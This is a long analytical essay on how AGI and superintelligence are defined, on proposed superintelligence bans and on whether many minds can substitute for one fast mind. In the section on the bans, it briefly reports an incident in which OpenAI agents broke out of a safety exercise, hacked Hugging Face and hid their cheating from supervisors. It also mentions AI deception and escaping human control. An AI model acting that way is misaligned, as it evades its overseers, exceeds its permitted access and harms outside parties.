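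- 1 second: recognising objects in a picture or answering trivia questions
- 1 minute: looking up a fact or answering questions about a short text
- 1 hour: sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient or writing a short article
- 1 day: negotiating a business deal or reviewing a scientific paper
- 1 month: founding a startup or writing a new operating system
- 1 year: basically everything

A (*t*, *n*)-AGI outperforms any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year. This standard excludes firms and states, which can't outperform humanity as a whole because humanity includes them and could give them the job.

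In the same notation, the DeepMind threshold with 20,000 experts corresponds roughly to a (10 years, 20,000)-AGI. Ngo's group does 8 billion person-years of work, 40,000 times as much, but in a tenth of the time. Neither threshold is strictly higher, because a system might beat humanity at everything people can do in a year and still fall short of a small field that had ten years to build on its own results. Ngo thinks such cases are rare, because people can almost always break a longer project into parts that do not require a grasp of the whole. He gives the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a project that took much longer than a year.

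Ngo's version also has looser rules for both sides. Only the humans have a time limit. He doesn't specify how many copies of the AI run or for how long, although he suggests that the share of the world's computing power they need would be a principled measure. He sets no cutoff date for the technology the humans may use. If the 8 billion people may use the AI of their own time, the threshold rises whenever AI improves. Genewein and colleagues fixed a date to avoid this problem.

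A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that *t* ignores the time experts spend preparing. A leading string theorist can take one second to answer some questions that no AI of 2023 could answer, but only after years of work on those questions. Ngo replied that the years of research are the real task, so an AI would need a correspondingly large *t* to match them, and that asking only about the expert's own specialism is an unfair test. This answers the objection, but anyone who applies the definition must then decide when the work on each task began.

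The same reader argued that tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month. The reader expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought language models would not manage the invention without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but predicted that it would master them closer together in time than people would otherwise expect.

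Progress since then has been uneven. In 2023 Ngo judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years short of 1-hour AGIs. He predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI runs at OpenAI constructed a proof that a fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" in finite time when a force is added. Yet Genewein and colleagues judge current models not general enough to be AGI, even by the standard of the median human. A single value of *t* for "most cognitive tasks" would not show this unevenness.

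### Whether AGI is already superintelligence

Yampolskiy denies that there is a threshold between AGI and superintelligence. In *Human ≠ AGI* he defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn, and argues that people don't meet this definition. One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who imagined cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random but fixed order. The signals would carry the same information as before, but LeCun was sure that the child's brain would never learn to see as well as it would have with the nerve intact. Since there are things no human can learn, a human-level AI need not be an AGI.

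An AGI in Yampolskiy's sense could learn every learnable skill. He adds that it could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, and concludes that there is no difference between the two:

$$\text{human-level AI} \le \text{AGI} = \text{superintelligence}$$

He infers from this that the debate over "takeoff", or how quickly AI will go from human level to far beyond it, can be settled "from definitions", and that takeoff will be fast.

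Chalmers's subscripts can separate two senses of "AGI". AGI₁ is a system at the level of the median human, as Genewein and colleagues use the term, and AGI₂ is a system that can learn anything learnable. AGI₂ is superintelligent almost by definition, but this implies nothing about AGI₁, which Yampolskiy calls human-level AI. He writes that the gap between humans and AGI is far greater than the gap between AGI and superintelligence. He therefore still accepts a large gap above human level, but uses "AGI" for systems at the top of it instead of the bottom.

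The conclusion about takeoff does not follow, because calling a system that outperforms 20,000 experts "AGI" does not shorten the time it takes to get there from a system at the level of the median human. That time depends on hardware, algorithms and money, and might be a month or thirty years.

The ability to learn a skill also doesn't guarantee a particular level of performance. Yampolskiy's AGI can learn any skill that an agent can learn efficiently, but a system could learn to do surgery, write symphonies and design chips, and still work too slowly to outdo a research field in a tenth of the time. His definition sets the widest possible range of tasks but doesn't specify the margin or the time allowed.

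A weaker version of his view is more plausible. Suppose a company builds an AI that is as good as a human expert in every field, but no better. It could run 20,000 copies at ten times human speed, which would do 200,000 expert-years of work in one year. That equals the workload in the DeepMind threshold, without any improvement in a single copy. The company might need only enough computers, so the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence could be short. The copies might not outperform 20,000 different human experts, however, because they would all share the same gaps in knowledge. This weaker view is a prediction about computers and teamwork, and evidence could refute it.

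Aguirre (2025) also sets a high bar for "AGI". *Keep the Future Human* defines it as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the same essay, describes this as the intelligence that a large group of top experts would have if combined, and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond it. Aguirre's AGI is close to what Genewein and colleagues call ASI. By contrast, Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, points out that the first ChatGPT was already "general" in a meaningful way in 2022, although it was below human level in most respects. She observes that people mainly use the term to predict that things will change sharply at some point, or that AI is not close to its ceiling. Forecasters can make either prediction without the term by specifying what will change or what AI will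 become able to do.

### What the proposed bans would cover

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. If it became law, anyone who builds AI would need to know where superintelligence starts. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports other bills with the same aim in the United States and the United Kingdom.

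The best-known appeal for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Its supporters include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

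A few weeks earlier, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill defines artificial superintelligence but does not ban it. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, help Congress assess whether they could become superintelligent, and develop options for preventing or managing that. The options include nationalisation, which MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes with approval.

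Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, use similar language for a permanent prohibition. The three definitions differ in almost every element:

| Text | Baseline | Tasks | Margin | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "All humans" | "Essentially all" cognitive tasks | Significantly better | None |
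| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Humans, unspecified | "Most" domains or tasks | Equal or better | Must also work autonomously for long periods, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control |
| Sanders-Casar summary | Humans, unspecified | "A broad range" of domains or tasks | Equal or better | None, but a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts |

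The *Statement* would not cover any AI model now on the market, because today's models are superhuman at many tasks but not at essentially all of them. Its effect on models in development is less clear. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and a system might meet the individual standard years before the collective one. A ban on *development* also has to apply before the finished system exists, when nobody can test how well it performs, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's aims or a forecast of the system's abilities.

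The Hawley-Blumenthal definition is much easier to meet, because a system only has to equal human performance in most domains. The system must satisfy all three conditions, but "potentially" and "plausibly" weaken the one about escaping control. The best AI agents of 2026 can work on a large project for days. Genewein and colleagues mention one that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. If "human" means a typical adult, there is a serious case that such agents already qualify, or would after easy modification, which the bill also counts. They probably do not qualify if it means an expert in each field. The answer would have little practical effect, because the bill's testing duties apply to a separate category defined by computing power.

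The low standard in the Sanders-Casar summary carries criminal penalties. Aguirre, who wants governments to prevent superintelligence, wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose systems already matched typical humans on a wide variety of tasks. If he was right, ChatGPT and its main competitors had met the summary's standard for an illegal superintelligence at least eighteen months before the bill appeared.

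Reports of the bill as unveiled give a stricter standard, under which a system that only matched humans would not qualify. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the banned system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call describes it as one that exceeds human cognition across domains. Neither description specifies which humans, and today's leading models outdo a typical adult in many domains.

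Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Current AI can deceive. The sponsors' announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating from their human supervisors.

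*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. This seems largely correct as a description of the bill's reach. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs from the technology. A supporter could also defend a low threshold as a safety margin, since a ban that takes effect only once a superintelligence exists may come too late. But in that case superintelligence would be the reason for a law that actually targets a much larger class of ordinary and near-future systems.

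Some drafters count computation instead of measuring performance. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls a system "advanced" if its developer used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train it. Supporters of an international ban have also used computation, drafting treaties that cap the computing power for training. An inspector can check such a limit before training ends, without deciding what "human" means. Aguirre, who proposes hard caps of this kind, adds that governments could enforce them through the few companies that make the specialised chips.

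A limit on computation can ban weak models and allow strong ones. A treaty that set the cap at $10^{24}$ operations, for example, would prevent anyone from training another GPT-4, which hardly anyone calls superintelligent. Outside estimates put that 2023 model at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A cap of $10^{26}$ could miss strong models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of between threefold and sixfold improvement a year. Even at the slower rate, a model that needed $10^{26}$ operations when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in 2025 would need only about $3 \times 10^{25}$ a year later, so a leading model of late 2026 could fall below the bill's limit.

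The Institute for Law & AI calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", which happens when a law uses a measurable feature as a stand-in for what lawmakers really care about, and the two diverge. Its example is the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed number of operations per second. Officials had to raise the number six times within a decade, and adversaries still got as much computing power as they needed.

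A cap on training also doesn't stop a company from running 20,000 copies of a permitted model at ten times human speed. Aguirre therefore proposes a second cap, on the computing power that developers use to run AI, partly to keep systems from operating too quickly. This would limit a system's speed and the number of its copies even if the law never mentioned speed or collective superintelligence.

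## Whether many minds can do the work of one fast mind

Bostrom's distinction between speed and collective superintelligence matters little under the substitution test if each can do the other's work with similar time, money and hardware.

For a fair comparison, suppose one mind runs at 1,000 times human speed and a group of 1,000 equally able minds runs at human speed. The single mind and the group then each do 1,000 hours of human thinking every hour.

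### Grace's one-way argument

Grace argues in *Superintelligence 5* that the fast mind can do anything the group can do, at least as well, but that the reverse is false. The group benefits from its numbers only on work that can be split into parts. Its members must usually spend more effort communicating, and none of them can finish a single part as quickly as the fast mind could.

If 1,000 clerks each take an hour to read a contract, together they can read 1,000 contracts in an hour. One clerk working 1,000 times as fast reads each contract in 3.6 seconds, so that clerk also finishes all 1,000 in an hour. But if there is only one contract, the fast clerk finishes it in 3.6 seconds, and the 1,000 ordinary clerks would take far longer. Grace's own example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, whereas ten people searching separately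 would find it only a bit faster than one.

She considers the objection that people in groups know different things and approach problems differently, so a group can do much more productive thinking than one person. She answers that a single fast system could also use varied approaches, at different times.

People are not very good at giving themselves a second opinion. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked volunteers factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses reduced the error, but an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from somebody else, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. Someone who thinks 1,000 times faster could do three weeks' thinking in half an hour, but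 would still have the same education and blind spots.

A fast computer could match the diversity of 1,000 different minds by running them in turn. Whether to call that one mind or a population is a choice of words. Having many minds doesn't guarantee diversity, since copies of one AI model share the same gaps in knowledge.

Grace's argument also depends on the word "comparable". To replace 1,000 specialists, the fast mind would have to remember what each of them knows and keep track of 1,000 unfinished jobs, and speed alone doesn't give it the memory to do that.

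### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the limit on groups precise in 1967. Let $s$ be the share of a task that is serial work, whose steps must be done one after another, and suppose that $n$ workers can divide the rest perfectly. Compared with one worker, the group finishes the task faster by a factor of

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

Suppose a tenth of a task is serial. With 1,000 workers, the speedup is $S = 1/(0.1 + 0.0009)$, or about 9.9. If the task takes one person 1,000 hours, the group needs 100 hours for the serial part and 54 minutes for the rest. Even a million workers could not finish in under 100 hours. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed does both parts faster and finishes in one hour.

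| Serial share of the task | Speed-up from 1,000 workers | Speed-up from one mind at 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 91 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1,000 |

The group loses half its advantage when a thousandth of the work has to be done in sequence. If a tenth of the work does, a single mind running at ten times human speed would beat the group.

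Amdahl's law describes a task of fixed size, and in 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. Suppose a review of scientific papers needs one hour of planning, after which 1,000 readers each spend nine hours on their share. The group would finish in ten hours, about 900 times faster than one person, who would need 9,001. A mind 1,000 times faster than a person would need about nine hours. The group finishes almost as soon as the fast mind because planning is such a small share of the work.

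Neither calculation includes the time spent coordinating. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why adding programmers to a late project can make it later. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, $n$ people form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but messages then have to travel up and down it, which adds serial steps.

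### Whether every problem can be divided

Amdahl's law doesn't show how large the serial share of a task is. Some work only looks serial. A person adding up a million numbers would keep a running total, and each step would depend on the one before. But a large group could add the numbers in pairs, keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds.

Theorists have asked whether a trick like this always exists. They use P for the problems that one computer can solve efficiently, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson, 2026) defines NC as the problems that many processors can solve in "polylogarithmic" time. The number of processors may grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, but the time may grow only as a fixed power of the logarithm of that size.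 For a million items, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, so a few hundred rounds would be typical. Every problem in NC is also in P, but no one knows whether every problem in P is in NC.

Most theorists think that some problems in P, the class of problems one computer can solve efficiently, can't be solved much faster by many computers working in parallel. The most likely candidates are the "P-complete" problems, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. The standard example is working out the output of an electronic circuit, where each gate's output depends on the gates that feed it.

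Another example is finding the closely connected core of a social network. You first delete everyone with fewer than three friends in the network. This may leave others with fewer than three, so you delete them too, and repeat until everyone left has at least three. Extra workers can share each round of deletions, but they can't start the next round until the current one is finished.

Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson added an example in October 2026. Each cell on a grid has one of two states, and at every step it adopts the state of most of its four neighbours, or keeps its own if they are tied. In 1997 Cristopher Moore conjectured that a fast parallel method could predict the state of any cell without replaying the whole history. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson proved that this prediction problem is P-complete, so Moore's conjecture is false unless P equals NC.

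Their result still contains that "unless", and so do results in the November paper *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition* (Blin, Couto and colleagues, 2026). No proof either way seems to have appeared by early December. This could change quickly, because AI systems are now settling old questions in complexity theory. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, November 25, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication. The AI had to show that no faster method exists, which Aaronson had not expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

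The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow is more doubtful that such methods will carry over. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he concludes that Anthropic's proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, such as NC and P. On December 3, he wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there were still no good approaches to P versus NP itself.

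An answer to NC versus P would matter less for comparing fast minds with groups than one might expect. Even if P and NC differ, large groups could still help a great deal. A group that cut a trillion-step task to a million steps would speed it up a millionfold, although a million steps is still far more than a few hundred. Blin and colleagues report that nobody knows whether every problem in P allows this more modest speed-up. If P and NC were equal, the parallel method might still require more processors than anyone could build.

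The work of finding an approximate answer can also be much easier to divide. For the network problem, Blin and colleagues cite a fast parallel method that gets within a factor of slightly more than two of the right answer. Any fast parallel method that reliably got closer than a factor of two would prove that P equals NC. A group might therefore match the fast mind if a rough answer is good enough, but fall behind if the answer has to be exact.

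### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, apply this theory to AI. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems move, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They use sudoku as an analogy. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so they would have to wait for each other. Extra people would therefore speed up a stack of easy puzzles but not one hard puzzle, even if both took the same total work.

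Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so they can perform only a fixed number of serial steps before producing the next piece of text. For a problem that needs more steps, widening the layers helps only if they become impractically wide. A model can get around this limit by writing out a chain of reasoning, because each step can start from what it has just written. A chain twice as long allows about twice as many serial steps.

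Physicists have shown that billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls could, in principle, carry out any computation. A method that always predicted the balls' positions without working through the collisions in order would therefore be a shortcut for every such computation. Liu and colleagues argue that no such shortcut exists if, as is widely assumed, P contains problems outside NC.

They acknowledge that this applies to the hardest cases of a problem. Most cases in practice may be easy to divide, and an approximate parallel answer may be good enough. They also exclude problems so hard that the total amount of computation is the main obstacle. One example is breaking a code by trying every key, which is ideal work for a group because each member can try different keys.

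The hypothesis seems most convincing for long simulations and least convincing for short questions. Liu and colleagues argue that even grade-school mathematics is inherently serial, because its problems can form chains of calculations of any length. But the school problems in the usual test need only a handful of calculations, so a group loses little by having to do them one after another.

### Long reasoning against many attempts

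Researchers can test part of this directly by giving a language model a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) and comparing two ways of using them. The model can write one long chain of reasoning, or it can answer the question many times in short chains and take the most common answer, which is called majority voting.

Liu and colleagues reproduce results from Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, who trained a model to control the length of its reasoning. Longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting with the same number of tokens, on average across four sets of competition mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues also cite Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that on PhD-level science questions, longer reasoning kept improving accuracy until the model ran out of room for more text, whereas the benefit from voting levelled off.

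Other experiments favour many attempts under some conditions. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a model did best on easy questions by revising one answer repeatedly, but on harder questions by splitting its computation between revisions and fresh starts. Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models keep thinking after they would normally have stopped. Accuracy rose and then fell, and majority voting among separate attempts was up to 20% more accurate with the same amount of computation. A fresh attempt may avoid an early mistake that a long chain of reasoning can build on.

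These two sets of results do not count equally for and against Grace's argument. A group of short-thinking copies can't replace one long chain on questions where the long chain wins. But where many attempts win, a fast system could make those attempts one after another and take the same vote, so it would do as well as the group.

However, majority voting is a poor model of a group because the voters never talk, divide up the work or check each other's reasoning. A research team that worked this way would make little progress. A better comparison would use groups whose members can cooperate.

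### Teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program merged their results. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated among themselves, and the fourth combined a coordinator with debate. The study covered 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

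They gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget, so each team member got fewer rounds of reasoning than an agent working alone. This resembles the comparison between one fast mind and many slower ones, since both sides do about the same amount of thinking. The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the percentage by which the best and worst kinds of team did better or worse.

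| Tasks | Single agent succeeds | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

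On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%). The results depended mostly on whether the work could be divided. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. In Minecraft, an agent that wanted to craft a wall had to look up the recipe, move the materials into place and then craft it. Teams turned these few steps into separate assignments and used much of their budget on messages. The two kinds of task scored almost the same on the paper's measure of complexity (0.41 and 0.42), so difficulty alone does not explain the opposite results.

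The −70% result in Minecraft is weaker evidence against groups than it appears, because each added agent took a share of a fixed budget. A company that adds workers usually adds their working hours too. With a full budget each, the agents might have matched the single agent, but one of them would still have had to find the recipe before any of them could craft the wall.

The financial result goes against Grace's claim, which implies that a single agent with the same total budget should have done at least as well as the team. It could have read the news, the filings and the operational reports in turn. But in the records that Kim and colleagues examined, single agents searched one thing after another without covering enough material. An agent can also keep only a limited record of its earlier steps. One fast agent of this kind would therefore have been a poor substitute for the team, though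 a fast enough computer could have run the team's members one at a time. The team's advantage came from how it organised the work, and did not require its members to work simultaneously.

Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most four agents, using models that are now more than a year old. They also found that using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks, so their figures may not apply to better models.

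*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes larger teams of agents building web applications. As the researchers added agents, the number of tokens used per agent fell until the team had around eight agents, then rose. If the agents had only been dividing a fixed amount of work, the number would have kept falling, so the rise suggests that coordination eventually used more tokens than the division of labour saved. This finding is about token use under one way of organising agents, and a larger team might still be worth using if it finished sooner.

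### Groups of people

Psychologists have also looked for a general ability that belongs to groups. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence or "c", accounted for more than 40% of the variation in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher on it if their members were better at reading emotions from people's faces and spoke for more equal shares of the conversation.

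If this is right, predicting what a group can do requires knowing how its members interact as well as how clever each one is. Two later papers disputed it. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-examined the earlier data and found little support for one general factor. In three new studies, Timothy Bates and Shivam Gupta (2017) found that the members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies, with more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did.

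The factor probably exists, though researchers still dispute its strength and causes. These studies don't settle whether adding people can replace speed, because none compared a group of five with one person who had five times as long. The groups were also tiny compared with a research field.

Evidence from science covers much larger groups. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The participant did not post the data, and such lists may simply include a similar number of advances from every period.

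The same participant blamed the organisation of science, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so most new work goes unnoticed however many people produce it. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), said each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last. This participant also doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and still advance as quickly as it does now, as it could if extra scientists added nothing.

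A formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 separates these explanations:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, and is negative if they make discoveries harder. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, 1,000 times as many researchers would make discoveries only about 32 times as fast. If the original researchers instead thought and experimented 1,000 times faster, they would make discoveries 1,000 times as fast, whatever $\lambda$ was.

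Harder discoveries slow down both fast researchers and large groups. Only duplication and poor organisation, which $\lambda$ describes, put large groups at a particular disadvantage. The decline in advances per scientist reflects both kinds of problem, so we can't use it by itself to measure how much worse a large group is than a fast mind.

### When the difference disappears

One fast mind and many slower ones can substitute for each other when the work splits into independent parts. A law firm with 10,000 contracts to check by Friday has no reason to care whether one system reads them in turn or thousands read them at once, as long as the price and quality are the same.

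The difference also disappears when something other than thinking takes up nearly all the time, as in a ten-year drug trial. Most laboratory science falls in between, because faster thinking shortens the time between experiments but not the experiments themselves. If a project requires 100 day-long experiments, each depending on the last, even infinitely fast thinking can't finish it in under 100 days.

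The difference between many minds and one fast mind is real for long chains of thought in which each step depends on the one before, as in an exact simulation or some proofs. A group may find a method with fewer steps, but after that, adding members of the same ability doesn't shorten the chain.

The limit on resources complicates the substitution test, because extra copies of a system are easier to buy than extra speed. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade continued for another ten years, the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow by a factor of ten billion. People could then run ten billion AI instances for every one they can run now, but this does not mean that they could run one instance ten billion times faster. Liu and colleagues note that past progress relied on hardware that does many calculations in parallel,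 and they want chip designers to work on faster serial processors as well. A company might therefore afford 1,000 copies of a system years before it could buy one copy that runs 1,000 times faster.

It could also combine the two. If each of $n$ workers thinks $v$ times as fast as a human, Amdahl's law becomes

$$S = \frac{v}{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

If a tenth of a task must be done serially, 1,000 workers at ten times human speed finish it about 99 times faster than one person. Doubling their speed would double the speedup to 198 times, while doubling their number would raise it by less than 1%. On a task with no serial work, either change would double the speedup. Speed and number are therefore separate quantities, and an AI system can have a lot of both. Estimating how soon it will finish a job requires both figures and the serial share of the job, which the labels "speed" and "collective"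 do not provide.

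## Whether a better mind is more than a faster one

A thousand people, or one person who thinks a thousand times faster, can still fail at a problem because none of them has the right idea. Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, describes a system that would have that idea. Critics call this an empty category because they think a mind that looks smarter is only reaching the same results sooner or with more memory.

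### The dog's mind at high speed

Vinge asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Speeding up a mind shortens the time between its thoughts but doesn't change their sequence. So if a dog that lived for a thousand years would never work out that there is no largest prime number, a dog that thought a thousand times faster would not work it out in a year. In that case, dogs and people differ in more than speed. Vinge added that a "cleverly rewired" dog mind might do better at high speed, since rewiring changes the sequence of thoughts.

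The thousand-year-old dog is a thought experiment, so the argument rests on intuition, though a strong one. The computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed a human version, which *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) reproduces. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected special relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution, and sped him up by a factor of 1,000. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. But calling Einstein or Max Planck 1,000 times more intelligent than this man also seemed wrong to him. If both intuitions are right, the difference between this man and Einstein or Planck can't be expressed as a multiple of speed.

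The case is less secure for humans than for the dog, because people can change their minds. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, a prominent opponent of atomic theory, accepted it in 1909 after new experiments.

In 2022, Aaronson debated the psychologist Steven Pinker over whether "superintelligence" is a coherent concept, and gave a qualified yes. He used a similar example with Einstein himself. *Einstein Years* (2022), a physicist's blog post, describes it as a simulated Einstein who runs 1,000 times faster and so does a thousand years of thinking in one year. Aaronson thought that such a system would surely be superintelligent in theoretical physics. It would run at the same speed as Davis's scientist, so any difference in their results would come from the minds themselves. The fast Einstein might still disappoint, because the real one spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity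 and electromagnetism without finding it.

### Animals and missing abilities

Bostrom compares humans with other animals to argue that neither raw computing power nor numbers can explain human achievements. Elephants and whales probably have more computing power in their brains than people do. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and human instructors have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively, but none of these animals has complex language or makes long-term plans. Even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have both abilities. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference comes from specific features of the human brain. He describes a quality superintelligence as one at least as far above people as people are above these animals.

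Bostrom's other comparison is with people who have congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes although they may be normal in most other respects. Recognising a tune therefore seems to need specialised brain circuits as well as general intelligence. Bostrom infers that humans may lack other useful talents because no human has the circuits for them. People can recognise a face at a glance because the brain has dedicated circuits for vision, and a mind with equally good circuits for programming might notice a fault in a long program just as easily.

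Someone with amusia could still identify a tune, though much more slowly, by measuring the pitch of each note and comparing the list with a printed score. A critic can therefore argue that the talent they lack is a shortcut, and that the apparent difference in kind is really one of speed.

Both comparisons also set ordinary human ability against something below it. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has experience of intelligence above the human range. Someone could accept what he writes about elephants and amusia and still believe that humans have already crossed the last important threshold.

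### Doing any computation by hand

The most general argument against quality superintelligence comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following fixed rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable. A person with a pencil can follow the same rules, so if a superintelligence is a computer program, a person with enough time and paper could work through it line by line and arrive at the same answers.

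Bostrom concedes this in a note to his chapter. He writes that someone could teach a typical person with an IQ of 85 to do it, and perhaps even an unusually gifted and docile chimpanzee.

In the 2014 reading group, one participant objected that people make too many mistakes to carry out a long computation. Another answered that people could guard against errors by organising the work well. If someone gets 5% of steps wrong at random, doing each step three times and taking the majority result cuts the error rate to about 0.7%, and more repetitions lower it further. Mistakes therefore make the computation slower but not impossible.

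Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, applied a similar idea to learning. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* quotes him describing human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He argued that such a system can, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

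But if the argument from computability shows that humans and superintelligences differ only in speed, it shows the same of humans and Bostrom's gifted chimpanzee, so it proves too much. Bostrom replies that the person with an IQ of 85 presumably could not develop general relativity independently with the memory and time that people actually have. Carrying out a procedure that someone else supplies is a different ability from working out which procedure to use. Another member of the reading group imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast computer. The monkey would know that it wanted bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them.

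### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a more ambitious argument that treats people and chimpanzees differently. He holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes the main passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

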